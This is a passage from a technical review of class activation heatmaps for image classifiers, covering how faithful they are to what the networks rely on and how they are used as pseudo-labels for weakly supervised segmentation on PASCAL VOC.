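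These large gains show that adding shape information can improve masks. But the module also gave the network extra features, so texture bias may not have caused the original errors. Kho and colleagues didn't measure how much either version relied on texture.

In *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2020) deliberately gave one network a strong shape bias and another a strong texture bias by training them on repainted pictures, labelled by shape for the first and by texture for the second. In a photograph of a tabby cat, the shape-trained network's CAM highlighted the head, while the texture-trained network's CAM highlighted the lower body and front legs. If this is typical, texture bias would spread the map over furry areas rather than concentrate it on the face, and concentration on the face would come from local shape. But Li and colleagues show only a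 few pictures and no overlap scores.

Training a model to rely less on texture may not make its heatmaps trace complete outlines either. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that heatmaps of a ResNet-50 trained on repainted images still highlighted small patches rich in texture rather than whole objects.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested object detectors, which learn from human-drawn boxes. A detector built on the network trained only on repainted images scored 70.6 on PASCAL VOC, almost the same as the 70.7 for one built on an ordinary network. Training the network on both repainted and ordinary images raised the score to 74.0, and further training on ordinary images raised it to 75.1. More varied training images may therefore have helped more than the preference for shape did.

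### Why a head can be enough

A classifier needs only enough evidence to pick the right label, and a small part of the object often provides it. BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 in which each cell of the feature map depends only on a small square of the image. With squares 9 pixels wide, the right class was among the network's five best guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. The figure was 86.4% with 33-pixel squares and 92.9% for the unrestricted ResNet-50. Squares this small might show part of an eye or a few feathers, but hardly ever a whole bird. These results don't show whether the useful squares were on the object, since small patches of water or grass can also predict the class.

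The parts that carry the evidence depend on the other classes. Suppose a network has to tell ducks from geese, with equal numbers of each. If 2% of the patches in duck photographs show a duck bill and 0.1% of those in goose photographs show a similar-looking bill, then p(duck | bill) = 0.02/(0.02 + 0.001) = 0.95. Webbed feet are equally common in both, so p(duck | feet) = 0.5, no better than guessing. If the second class were trucks instead of geese, feet would appear only in duck photographs, and p(duck | feet) would be 1. The ideal map for a duck therefore changes with the second class, even though the duck's mask stays the same.

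This fits Bae and colleagues' explanation of why their corrections to CAM helped most with bird species. A network trained only to recognise "bird" might give better masks of the same photographs, because it could use every part birds share.

#### Doctors and nurses

A part can also carry evidence only because of how the photographs were collected. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses on the top 250 image search results for each. The network did well on other photographs from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on the test set. The Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network had labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors.

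In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. A rule that calls every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would have been right for (78 + 93)/2 = 85.5% of the training photographs. On a test set with as many men as women in each job, the same rule would be right only half the time. If the test set was close to that balance, the network must also have used other evidence to reach 82% accuracy.

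Selvaraju and colleagues then added photographs of female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of photographs per class the same. After retraining, the network reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set. The improvement is better evidence that the network had relied on gender than the maps alone, because a map could highlight a face for many reasons, and changing the mix of men and women tested gender specifically.

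A localisation score would not have revealed this problem, because the highest point of the map was probably on the person and would have counted as a hit in the pointing game. The map would also have made a poor mask of a doctor, since a face is only a small part of a person.

#### Hiding the head

Hide-and-Seek, ACoL, ADL and CutMix all remove some of the evidence during training to widen the map. If the duck's head is missing, the network can get the label right only by using something else. In the duck grid, with "boat" as the other class, hiding the head lowers the duck logit from 19/9 to 11/9 and the probability of "duck" from about 75% to 56%. The gradient that raises the duck logit therefore grows from 25% to 44% of its maximum, which pushes the earlier layers more strongly toward detecting the body and the tail.

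But the same gradient also reaches the water. With the head hidden, each water cell scores 3 and the body only 2, so ACoL's second classifier would learn mostly from water. Photographs of boats on water would counter this by teaching the network that water doesn't distinguish ducks from boats. If the training set has few such photographs, hiding the head may spread the map over the lake as readily as over the duck. Zhu and colleagues likewise argue that erasing inevitably raises scores on background related to the object. This may be one reason why none of these methods beat CAM overall when Choe and colleagues retested them.

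Erasing changes what the network learns, unlike Qiu's combined maps, which changed only the display. A network trained with erasing may have learned to use the duck's body, or more of the water, so a wider map from it can still be faithful.

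## Testing whether the network or the map is at fault

When a map misses the object, the network may have relied on something else in the photograph, or the map may show the evidence in the wrong place. The map alone isn't enough to tell which happened. The tests below start with those that don't change the photograph, because altering it causes other problems.

### Check the layer and the code

Copying the layer from a list is not enough, because the listed layer may not suit the network. The documentation of pytorch-grad-cam, a widely used software library, lists a usual layer for each kind of network. For a ResNet this is the last block, which is the right choice because its output feeds the pooling. For a Swin Transformer it is the first normalisation layer of the last block, where Cai found most methods no better than random channel weights. For a DenseNet it is the last entry of the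 feature extractor. The common torchvision version applies another ReLU between this entry and the pooling, and a ReLU there can change a Grad-CAM map, as the duck grid showed.

If the network ends in pooling and one linear layer, two quick checks will catch most mistakes in computing the map. The raw Grad-CAM values, before the ReLU and the normalisation, should add up to the logit minus the bias. In the duck grid, they add up correctly to 8/9 + 2/9 + 3 · 3/9 = 19/9. HiResCAM should also give the same value as Grad-CAM in every cell. If either check fails, the layer or the code is wrong, and the mismatch between the map and the mask isn't yet evidence about the network.

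The mask also has to go through the same resizing and cropping as the photograph. Karjauv, for example, shrank each photograph until its shorter side was 256 pixels, kept the central 224-pixel square, and did the same to the annotations. Resizing the mask without cropping it would move outlines near the edge by about half a grid cell, and by more in a wide photograph.

### Compare variants on the same network

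Computing several variants of the map for one network and one photograph takes little extra work. If the maps disagree, at least some must be misleading, because the network and photograph are the same. Agreement is weaker evidence that the maps are accurate, since some variants are algebraically equivalent.

Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco did this for five variants in their colonoscopy study, *endoExplain*. They trained EfficientNet-B0, ResNet-34 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, each with three random seeds, to tell polyps from other images of the lower gut. Before training, they set aside 1,000 polyp photographs with lesion masks and compared file hashes to keep copies out of the training data. For the main analysis, they used the EfficientNet-B0 with the best validation result. It gave 172 of the 1,000 photographs a polyp score of at least 0.90.

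| Map | Peak outside the lesion, main network | Lowest and highest rate among the nine networks |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 50.6% | 10.5% to 93.0% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 62.2% | 13.4% to 98.3% |
| XGrad-CAM | 54.7% | 20.3% to 59.9% |
| HiResCAM | 5.8% | 2.3% to 65.7% |
| Eigen-CAM | 4.1% | 4.1% to 25.0% |
| Blob at the centre | 47.1% | |
| Random heatmap | 82.6% | |

All the rates are for the same 172 photographs. A user who saw only the Grad-CAM maps would conclude that the network often relies on areas outside the polyp, while HiResCAM would lead to the opposite conclusion. Grad-CAM did no better than a blob at the centre. Eigen-CAM did best even though its formula ignores the class, so a low rate does not prove that the explanation is good.

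The gap between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM is suspicious because EfficientNet-B0 ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, so Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM should give identical maps at the layer just before the pooling. Unless there was an error in the code, the maps must have come from an earlier layer. The paper names the layer only as the "final convolutional block". In EfficientNet-B0, the last of the repeated blocks is followed by one more convolution and a nonlinear activation, so taking the maps from that block would explain the disagreement. But HiResCAM's guarantee doesn't apply there, so we couldn't conclude from its 5.8% that the network relied on the polyps. At the layer just before the pooling, all three methods would have had the same rate, but we can't tell what it would have been.

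The last column is perhaps more worrying, because retraining can take Grad-CAM from missing one polyp in ten to missing nine in ten. These ranges mix three architectures with three seeds, so they don't isolate the effect of the seed. Testing each network on its own high-scoring photographs instead gave sets of 38 to 356 photographs and Grad-CAM rates of 6.6% to 97.4%. Claims about a method, rather than one trained network, require repeated training.

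### Hide the object, then the background

The duck map can't tell us whether the ripple channel responds to ripples anywhere or only near a duck, but covering parts of the photograph can:

| Photograph | Duck logit, ripples anywhere | Duck logit, ripples only near a duck |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.11 | 2.11 |
| Duck covered | 1.00 | 0 |
| Water covered | 1.11 | 1.11 |

Covering the water lowers the logit by 1.00 in both networks, so hiding only the background would not have revealed the difference between them. In the right-hand column, the two losses add up to 3.11, which is more than the whole logit, because the water adds to the logit only while the duck is visible. The losses therefore can't be read as shares of the score.

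For a map that highlights the background, the two tests together suggest the following:

| Object hidden | Background hidden | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Score collapses | Score holds | The network relies on the object, and the map is misleading |
| Score holds | Score collapses | The network relies on the background, and the map is right |
| Score collapses | Score collapses | The network needs both |
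| Score holds | Score holds | Either is enough, or the evidence is spread over the whole image |

Karjauv ran both tests on five ImageNet classifiers and read the class scores cell by cell. The first two numeric columns give the share of photographs in which the true class scored highest in at least one cell outside the object's box, before and after covering the box. The last two give the share of cells on the object in which the true class scored highest, before and after covering everything outside the box.

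| Network | Background cell, unchanged | Background cell, object hidden | Object cells, unchanged | Object cells, background hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.5% | 28.7% | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| EfficientNet | 55.3% | 24.6% | 44.0% | 42.2% |
| ConvNeXt | 55.2% | 34.7% | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| Swin | 89.2% | 35.8% | 75.2% | 76.0% |
| MaxViT | 90.3% | 37.9% | 77.3% | 77.1% |

Hiding the background hardly changed the cells on the object, so those cells seem to get their evidence from the object. In the background cells, however, Swin looked 2.6 times as dependent on context as ResNet-50 before anything was hidden, but only 1.25 times as dependent with the object hidden, because much of Swin's apparent background evidence had come from the object through attention.

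Attention can't be the only way evidence from the object reaches distant cells, because EfficientNet has no attention between patches and still fell by almost 31 points. Its receptive fields are wide, and its blocks rescale each channel by an amount computed from the whole image, which may also spread that evidence.

With the object hidden, the true class still appeared in at least one background cell in 25% to 38% of photographs. This is a lenient measure of how often context alone can suggest the class, since a single cell is enough, and it doesn't mean that the network would classify those photographs correctly without the object. For some classes, context was nearly always enough. With the ball hidden, "basketball" still scored highest in some background cell in 98% of photographs for MaxViT and 96% for Swin, and Karjauv found that such cells often showed players and the court. A map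 that highlights the court would therefore correctly show what these networks respond to, even if it fits the ball badly.

#### When the cover itself changes the answer

For some classes, ResNet-50 found the true class in the background more often after the object was removed. The rate for jacamars, a family of forest birds, rose from 33.3% to 71.8%, and the increase was at least 17.8 percentage points for each of the twenty most affected classes. ResNet-50's small average drop therefore combines large increases for some classes with large decreases for others.

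One explanation is that the habitat triggers the animal's class when the animal is missing. Karjauv tested this on a photograph of a garden spider in its web. The cells on the web scored highest for "spider web" when the spider was visible, but several switched to "garden spider" when it was covered. Karjauv then had an image generator remove the spider and fill in the web behind it, and the cells went back to "spider web". Covering the same spot in this spiderless picture made them switch to "garden spider" again, as did covers of other colours, so the cover itself was causing the switch.

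This effect appears in one photograph, and Karjauv does not settle why it happens. But it could easily be mistaken for background reliance, and it could be inflating some of the rates in the table. The spider experiment suggests a control, which is to put the same cover on a picture without the object. If the class score rises there too, the test isn't reliable for the original photograph. Comparing a solid colour, a blur and a generated fill as covers also helps.

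The shape of the covered area can also reveal the object's class. On MS-COCO, where Karjauv covered segmentation masks instead of boxes, the object's class still appeared in some background cell in 53% to 84% of images, depending on the network. This is probably largely because COCO has only 80 classes and its scenes contain a lot of context, but a hole with the exact outline of a giraffe also shows that the object is a giraffe. A box reveals less about the object's shape, but it also hides some of the background.

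#### Evidence that has no place

If neither removal matters much, the network may be using something like overall colour. Kwark and colleagues (2026) tested this without a heatmap in *Anatomy of a Failure*. They trained ResNet-50 networks to find prostate tumours in infrared images of tissue and in ordinary images of the same tissue after staining. They then distorted colour, texture and shape one at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. Colour accounted for 79% of the infrared network's total response and texture for 1%, while the stained-tissue network responded to all three.

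In another test, the classifiers were retrained on images averaged down to a single colour value per channel. Accuracy fell by more than 20 points for stained tissue but by less than half a point for infrared images. A classifier like the infrared one would still produce a heatmap with a bright peak, because normalisation always creates one. Asking whether that peak shows the tumour or the background would be a mistake, because the network does about as well without any spatial information.

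### Delete what the map highlights

Hiding the whole background is an imprecise test if the map highlights one spot, such as a buoy beside a boat. A deletion test covers only the highlighted pixels and measures how far the class score falls. It needs a control because almost any damage to the image can lower the score of a confident prediction.

Suppose the highlighted region lies outside the object. If deleting it lowers the score clearly more than deleting a comparable region elsewhere, the map correctly shows background that the network uses. If the score falls no further than it does for the comparable region, the map is probably misleading, unless the image contains other evidence that can replace what was deleted. For example, if the network relies on water, deleting one patch of it won't lower the score much when there is more water beside it.

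Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco replaced the top 20% of each map's pixels with the average colour of ImageNet photographs. For the control, they replaced a random 20% of the pixels, and repeated this 20 times per image. The table gives the average fall in the polyp logit, so a negative number means that the logit rose:

| Deleted pixels | 172 high-scoring photographs | All 1,000 photographs |
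|---|---|---|
| Top of Grad-CAM | 0.80 | −0.36 |
| Top of Grad-CAM++ | 0.67 | −0.37 |
| Top of XGrad-CAM | 0.52 | −0.60 |
| Top of HiResCAM | 1.66 | 0.32 |
| Top of Eigen-CAM | 1.69 | −0.19 |
| Random pixels | 1.91 | 0.56 |

Random deletion lowered the score more than deleting the top region of any map. Without this control, all five methods would have seemed to pass on the high-scoring photographs.

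But the control may have been too harsh. If the software picked the 20% of pixels one by one, about a fifth of the pixels in every part of the image turned grey, which would damage texture everywhere, including on the polyp. The top of a heatmap is usually one or a few solid patches, and deleting those leaves the rest of the image intact. So the result doesn't show that the maps are worse than chance. A fairer control would move the highlighted region to another part of the image without changing its shape, as Qiu did with boxes on X-rays.

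The right-hand column is harder to explain. Only 239 of the 1,000 photographs had a polyp score of 0.80 or more, so in many of them the network probably detected more evidence against a polyp than for one. Covering some of the evidence against a polyp would raise the logit. Whatever the reason, the same maps from the same network pass or fail the test depending on which photographs are averaged.

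The maps also ranked differently by overlap than by deletion. Eigen-CAM had the highest mean IoU over all 1,000 photographs, at 0.269 against 0.219 for HiResCAM, but deleting the top region lowered the score only for HiResCAM.

Retraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar images. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes a test called remove-and-retrain, proposed by Hooker and colleagues. It deletes the top-ranked pixels from all the training images and trains new classifiers on what is left. Because the new networks are trained on images with grey patches, the patches can't lower accuracy merely by being unfamiliar. If the map found the important pixels, accuracy should fall steeply as more of them are deleted. However, the test takes extra computing time and measures the accuracy of different networks from the one the map describes.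 If the original network relied on ducks' heads and the new one learns to use the lake, accuracy may stay high even though the map of the original was right.

### A better pointing score without better faithfulness

Akter and colleagues measured both localisation and faithfulness on the brain-tumour slices described at the start (3,064 slices from 233 patients). They compared ordinary training of a ResNet-50 with training that adds a penalty when the Grad-CAM map of a flipped or cropped slice differs from the original slice's map after the same flip or crop. The penalty uses no tumour masks. They repeated both kinds of training on five splits of the data, keeping each patient's slices in the same subset.

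Three of the scores measure faithfulness. The deletion score removes pixels from the most to the least highlighted and averages the class probability as they are removed, so lower is better. The insertion score adds the pixels to an altered image in the same order, so higher is better. The third removes whole regions instead of pixels and is scaled so that higher is better.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With the consistency penalty |
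|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Peak inside the tumour | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Share of the map inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localisation measures improved, while one faithfulness measure improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The 0.05 changes are smaller than the spread between the five splits, and all the networks used the same random seed, so the test could have missed a small real change in faithfulness. Still, a reader who saw only the pointing score would have inferred an improvement that the faithfulness measures don't support.

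#### Pituitary tumours

The mismatch is largest for pituitary tumours. The ordinary networks classified 94.87% of these slices correctly, but the map's peak was inside the tumour in only 7.13% of them, and 3.21% of the map's total value was inside the tumour.

Grad-CAM's averaging can't have caused the highlighting outside the tumour, because Akter and colleagues took the maps from the last stage of the ResNet-50, directly before the pooling, where HiResCAM would have given the same result. So the cells outside the tumour did contribute most of the positive evidence. It is still uncertain which pixels influenced those cells, because their receptive fields are wider than the slice.

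Independent evidence also suggests that the network may be using the tumour's surroundings. Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the tumour type in this collection can be predicted without the tumour, from the anatomy and the choice of slice. Pituitary tumours, for example, grow at the base of the brain, so slices through them show different anatomy from most other slices.

The deletion results seem to confirm this at first. For pituitary tumours, the deletion score was 0.07 and the region-removal score was 0.91, both far better than for the other two tumour types. The highlighted tissue was mostly outside the tumour, and removing it destroyed the prediction.

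But the scores for meningioma, another of the three types, suggest a simpler explanation. Its insertion score was 0.96 and its deletion score 0.69, so the network gave "meningioma" a high probability both when most of the slice was missing and when most of it was there. If the network predicts meningioma for any badly damaged slice, the probability of "pituitary" will collapse whichever pixels are removed first. The low insertion score for pituitary, 0.43, fits this too. Running a fully altered slice through the network would show whether it has such a default prediction, and deleting random regions would show how much of the collapse is due to it. Covering the tumour alone would be the most direct test. If the network still predicted pituitary about as often, and the covers passed the control on tumour-free slices, the surroundings would be enough to produce that prediction.

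### Randomise the weights

A map can look convincing even if it has little to do with what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed testing for this by replacing the trained weights with random ones, recomputing the map for the same photograph, and comparing the two maps. If the map hardly changes, it can't be evidence that the network relies on the background or the object, because a network that has learned nothing produces nearly the same map.

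Adebayo and colleagues took an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet and reset its weights to random values in 17 steps, from the last layer backwards. They also ran a version that resets one layer at a time. Grad-CAM's maps changed, and so did plain gradients at the pixels. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, barely changed. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's to get sharper detail. This matters for masks because the sharp outlines that make Guided Grad-CAM attractive seem to come mostly from the edges in the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an ordinary edge detector produces strikingly similar pictures without any network.

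A second test compares maps from properly trained networks with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels. The images were small, such as handwritten digits, and training on the shuffled labels continued until the networks had memorised over 95% of them. Grad-CAM's maps again changed, becoming more broken up.

How much a map changes depends on the measure. For two methods that multiply a gradient by the image, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several steps of randomisation, although the ranking of the signed pixel values was no longer related to the original. Grad-CAM passed the test, but on a measure of structural similarity, its maps before and after randomisation were about as alike as those of the two methods that failed. That may be because any two coarse, smooth maps look similar on such a measure.

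Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result of the randomization test also depends on the images. If a digit is the only thing in the image, a random network may respond to it too, and two similar maps could both be right. They therefore built images containing two objects, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. A trained network's maps highlighted the espresso, while a random network's highlighted both. This was true even with Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test but passed on these images. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) likewise argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights.

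Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, which seems right. A map that passes depends on the network's weights, but it may still highlight the wrong evidence. For people who need masks, it might be more useful to also score the random network's maps against the true masks. If they score nearly as well as the trained network's maps, the localisation score mostly reflects where objects sit in the photographs.

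### What a mismatch or a match supports

Draelos and Carin argue that overlap with a mask should never be used to judge whether a map is faithful. Nobody can draw the regions a network used, and if people could, they wouldn't need the map. They do accept overlap as a way to judge the network, provided the map provably accounts for the score. In that case, they say, low overlap indicates that the network uses areas outside the object. Their own networks had low IoUs, so they conclude that these networks make some use of the background.

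That conclusion is too strong, because IoU is also low when all the evidence lies on a small part of the object, as in the duck grid with no weight on the water. The share of the map inside the mask is a better guide, although the proof covers cells, not pixels.

A mismatch alone shows only that one map, computed with this formula at this layer, does not fit the annotated object. To conclude that the network relies on the background, one must show that the score falls when the background changes, by more than in a fair control and with more than one kind of fill. Errors on unaltered photographs can also help. In the colonoscopy study, 702 of the 721 polyps in the training set had been dyed and lifted for removal. The main network found 98% of such polyps in the test set but only two of the six ordinary ones, and all 18 of its false alarms were photographs of dyed tissue left after a polyp's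 removal. Six ordinary polyps is a very small sample, and Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco call this an association, not proof, but it is a better reason to suspect the dye than a heatmap that peaks in the wrong place.

A match between the map and the mask supports the claim that the bright region coincides with the object. It doesn't show that the network used the object, since Eigen-CAM fitted the polyps best although it doesn't use the class. If hiding the object also sharply lowers the score, and hiding the background barely changes it, it is reasonable to conclude that the network relies on the object in photographs like these, though perhaps on only a small part of it.

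## Using thresholded maps as training labels

Weakly supervised segmentation trains a network to label every pixel of a photograph without using hand-drawn masks. Most methods make pseudo-masks from score maps and train on those instead.

### From image labels to pixel labels

Most studies use PASCAL VOC 2012, usually with 10,582 training photographs. Human-drawn masks for another 1,449 validation and 1,456 test photographs serve for scoring. The usual procedure has five steps:

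1. Train a classifier on the image labels. A photograph can show both a boat and a person, so the classifier makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class instead of using a softmax.
2. Compute a map for every class that the image label lists, and divide each map by its maximum.
3. Decide which pixels are background, and give every other pixel the class with the highest value. Researchers call the result a seed.
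4. Refine the seed so that its edges follow the edges in the photograph.
5. Train a segmentation network on the refined seeds as though people had drawn them.

Step 3 needs a rule because the classifier has no "background" class. The simplest rule is a threshold. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Self-supervised Image-specific Prototype Exploration for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, instead compute a background map from the class maps M_k:

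M_b = α(1 − max_k M_k)

α was set to 0.5 because CAM tends to cover only part of an object. With α = 1, the background map would be high on the parts that CAM misses.

If each pixel takes the label with the highest value, this formula is equivalent to a threshold. A pixel whose highest class value is m is foreground if m > α(1 − m), which rearranges to m > α/(1 + α). The threshold is 1/3 for α = 0.5 and 1/2 for α = 1. In the duck grid, α = 0.5 labels the head (1) and the three water cells (0.375) as duck but the body (0.25) as background. With α = 1, only the head is labeled as duck.

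Chen and colleagues use the background map less directly. For each pixel, they find the other pixels with similar features and assign the pixel to the class map or background map that best overlaps this group. They then average the features of the pixels assigned to each class and mark everything in the photograph that resembles the average. This raised the mean IoU of the seeds from 50.1% to 58.6%.

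For step 4, many researchers use a conditional random field (CRF), which tends to give neighbouring pixels of similar colour the same label. AffinityNet, another common tool, is a network that predicts whether nearby pixels belong to the same class and spreads the labels accordingly. It raised plain CAM from 48.0% to 58.1% in one comparison and to 61.0% in another. Either tool can move the edge of a mask to the edge of a boat's hull. But if the seed labels much of the lake as boat, refinement may well spread that label to the rest of the lake.

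### Why some errors average out

Suppose the seeds wrongly label 20% of the pixels showing trains as background, in random places that differ from photograph to photograph. The segmentation network is trained on many similar patches of railway carriage, 80% of them labelled "train". Its training loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches this share, so it learns to give "train" a probability of 0.8. Since 0.8 is more than half, it labels the whole carriage correctly, and its output is better than the labels it learned from.

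Now suppose the seeds label 80% of all rail pixels as train. By the same arithmetic, the network learns a probability of 0.8 and labels all the rails as train, which is worse than its training labels. Ten times as many photographs of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.8 more precise. Errors cancel only if the correct label is still the most common one among pixels that look alike. (A large network that trains for too long can also memorise individual errors, so even random ones don't always cancel.)

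Adding photographs of rails without trains would help, because step 2 produces no train map for them and all their rail pixels are labelled background. If these photographs contained as many rail pixels as the train photographs, the share of rail pixels labelled "train" would fall from 80% to 40%, so the network would learn to label rails as background.

Results on PASCAL VOC fit this account. In *Railroad is not a Train*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained a segmentation network on seeds with a mean IoU of 69.4%. The network scored 71.0% on the validation photographs, even though it lacked the image labels used to rule out absent classes in the seeds. The two figures come from different photographs, so they are only weak evidence that random errors cancelled.

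They also found that for every 100 boat pixels CAM labelled correctly, it labelled 74 water pixels as boat. SEAM, a 2020 method that trains the classifier to cover more of each object, raised the mean IoU over all classes from 48.0% to 55.4%. But the number of water pixels labelled as boat rose to 113 per 100 correct boat pixels, and the IoU for boats fell from 33.1% to 30.7%. A method can therefore raise the average IoU while making a systematic error worse. The network that *Threshold Matters in WSSS* trained on CAM masks still couldn't separate boats from water.

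Giving doubtful pixels less weight helps with some errors. In *Weakly Supervised Co-training with Swapping Assignments for Semantic Segmentation*, Yang, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) found that CAM labels are least reliable where the map's value is close to the threshold, and gave those pixels less weight in training. Without this weighting, their validation score fell from 76.2% to 72.5%. The weighting would not help with water that scores far above the threshold.

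### What each remedy adds

#### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks whatever stands out in a photograph, but not its class. Lee and colleagues gave the classifier an additional background map and penalised it when its combined maps disagreed with the saliency map. Water and rails mostly count as background in saliency maps, so this penalty moved them out of the boat and train maps. Water pixels fell from 74 to 10 per 100 correct boat pixels. IoU rose from 33.1% to 55.0% for boats and from 52.9% to 78.1% for trains.

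Saliency maps also have systematic errors. The saliency network often missed small people near a train, and matching its maps too closely hurt the results for sofas, chairs and dining tables. Lee and colleagues therefore treated a class as foreground only if more than 40% of its highlighted area overlapped the saliency map. This raised the seeds' score from 66.5% to 69.4%.

The saliency network was trained on human-drawn masks of other photographs, so this method uses more than image labels. But replacing it with a saliency network trained without such masks lowered the final validation score only from 71.0% to 68.8%.

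#### Language

Xie, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *Cross Language Image Matching for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, used CLIP to score the maps during training. They multiplied the photograph by the map to isolate the highlighted region, and trained the network so that this region matched "a photo of train" but not "a photo of railroad". They also trained it so that the rest of the photograph matched "train" as little as possible, and added a penalty to keep the highlighted area small.

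Adding the background descriptions raised IoU from 7.1% to 58.2% for boats and from 30.7% to 63.9% for trains. These gains are inflated because the version without the descriptions also lacked the area penalty and scored far below plain CAM on boats. With the area penalty already in place, the descriptions raised the mean IoU over all classes from 53.1% to 56.6%.

Someone also has to guess which backgrounds will be confusing and describe them. Agarwal and colleagues showed that CLIP itself sometimes relies on the background, recognising a bird by the water around it.

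#### Information already in the photographs

In *Fine-grained Background Representation for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, Yin, Im and colleagues (2024) sorted the background features of each photograph into eight groups and stored their centres. They then trained uncertain object pixels to resemble the typical features of their class and to differ from the stored backgrounds. This improved the seeds of three existing methods by 7.2, 1.7 and 0.7 points. The seeds determine what counts as background, so if they labelled rails as train in every photograph, rails would never be stored as background.

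*Region-CAM* needs neither outside data nor retraining. It adds up the positive gradients from several layers of the classifier, groups cells with similar features, and replaces each cell's value with the mean of its group. It groups and averages first with deep layers, whose groups roughly separate object from background, and then with shallow layers, whose groups follow edges. On the same ResNet-38, the seeds improved from 46.5% to 60.1%. The score for boats rose from 29.0% to 43.4% and the score for trains from 52.4% to 62.2%, both still well below the scores with saliency maps. Averaging within a group can fill in a boat's hull, but it doesn't remove a high score that covers a whole lake.

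These seed scores use the best background threshold. The average scores over all thresholds from 0 to 1 were 26.8% for CAM, 26.6% for LayerCAM and 38.4% for *Region-CAM*. LayerCAM led CAM by 7.5 points at the best threshold but had no lead in this average.

#### Pictures of the background alone

In *Weakly Supervised Object Segmentation by Background Conditional Divergence*, Baker, Emigh and Brockmeier (2025) train a network without score maps. It learns to cut an object out of its picture so that pasting the object onto a picture of empty background gives an image that looks statistically like a real one. The network could achieve this by cutting out the entire picture. To prevent that, they sort the backgrounds into groups and always paste the object onto a background from a different group than its original one, so that any leftover background looks out of place.

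Baker and colleagues tested this method on sonar images of shipwrecks and photographs of birds, not on PASCAL VOC. On the shipwrecks, the average overlap with the true masks was 36%, compared with 41% for a network of the same type trained on human masks. On the birds, it was 35.6%, while the best of the other methods without pretrained networks reached 72.1%. The method assumes that objects appear independently of their background, which is reasonable for wrecks but, as Baker and colleagues acknowledge, probably not for birds. It would also be a bad assumption for boats and trains.

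#### Scores on PASCAL VOC

| Method | Extra information | Seeds (training photographs) | Trained network (validation / test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CAM, refined with AffinityNet | None | 48.0% | 58.4% / 60.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | None | 58.6% | 68.8% / 69.7% |
| *Region-CAM* | None | 60.1% | Seeds only |
| Yin and colleagues | None | 62.9% | 71.8% / 73.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | None | 78.5% | 76.5% / 75.3% |
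| Xie and colleagues | CLIP and background descriptions | 56.6% | 69.3% / 68.7% |
| Lee and colleagues | Saliency maps | 69.4% | 71.0% / 71.8% |
| Yin and colleagues, with saliency | Saliency maps | 72.2% | 74.2% / 74.9% |
| Full supervision | Human-drawn training masks | Not needed | 77.6% / 79.7% |

The segmentation networks in the last column use a ResNet-101, except for the one in the first row, which uses the older VGG-16. A stronger network doesn't make up for the errors in plain CAM masks. Yang and colleagues trained a vision transformer directly on unrefined CAM masks, and it reached 56.0% on the validation photographs, compared with 80.5% for the same type of network trained on human masks.

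Better seeds don't always lead to a better final network. Lee and colleagues' seeds scored 6.5 points higher than the seeds Yin and colleagues made without saliency, but Lee and colleagues' trained network scored slightly lower. Refinement explains much of this, because it raised Yin and colleagues' seeds from 62.9% to 73.1%. An improvement in seeds alone, such as *Region-CAM*'s, may therefore shrink by the end of the procedure.

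The choice of segmentation network also affects the score. Yang and colleagues raised their validation score from 76.5% to 81.4% by replacing the ResNet-101 with a Swin Transformer, using pseudo-masks from the same method. A Swin-based network trained on human masks scored 83.4%. The gap between pseudo-masks and human masks was larger on the test photographs, where the scores were 78.4% and 83.7%.

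### CLIP and Segment Anything in 2026

The best results now come from large pretrained models. Segment Anything (SAM) outlines the object a user indicates, for example with a point or a box, and its third version, SAM3, also accepts text. *TAG* (2026) adapts SAM3 using only image labels for the new photographs and reaches 89.5% on PASCAL VOC. *ModuSeg* (2026) finds the outlines of possible objects, then names them by looking up similar features. It reaches 86.3% on the validation set and 86.6% on the test set without training a segmentation network. *DiCLIP* (2026) combines CLIP with an image generator and scores 78.8% and 78.9% on the same two sets.

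*TAG* reports a 6.9-point lead over the strongest CLIP- or SAM-based method in its comparison, but it leads *ModuSeg* by only about three points.

The top two scores are higher than those of the networks trained on human masks that served as upper bounds in 2024. But the original SAM learned from more than a billion masks on 11 million images, so "weakly supervised" describes only the labels for the new photographs, and the scores don't show that image labels are now better than masks. *Region-CAM* objects to combining SAM with methods that are supposed to use image labels alone. This objection is fair when ranking research methods, but it hardly matters to someone who just needs good masks.

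### Annotating a few images instead

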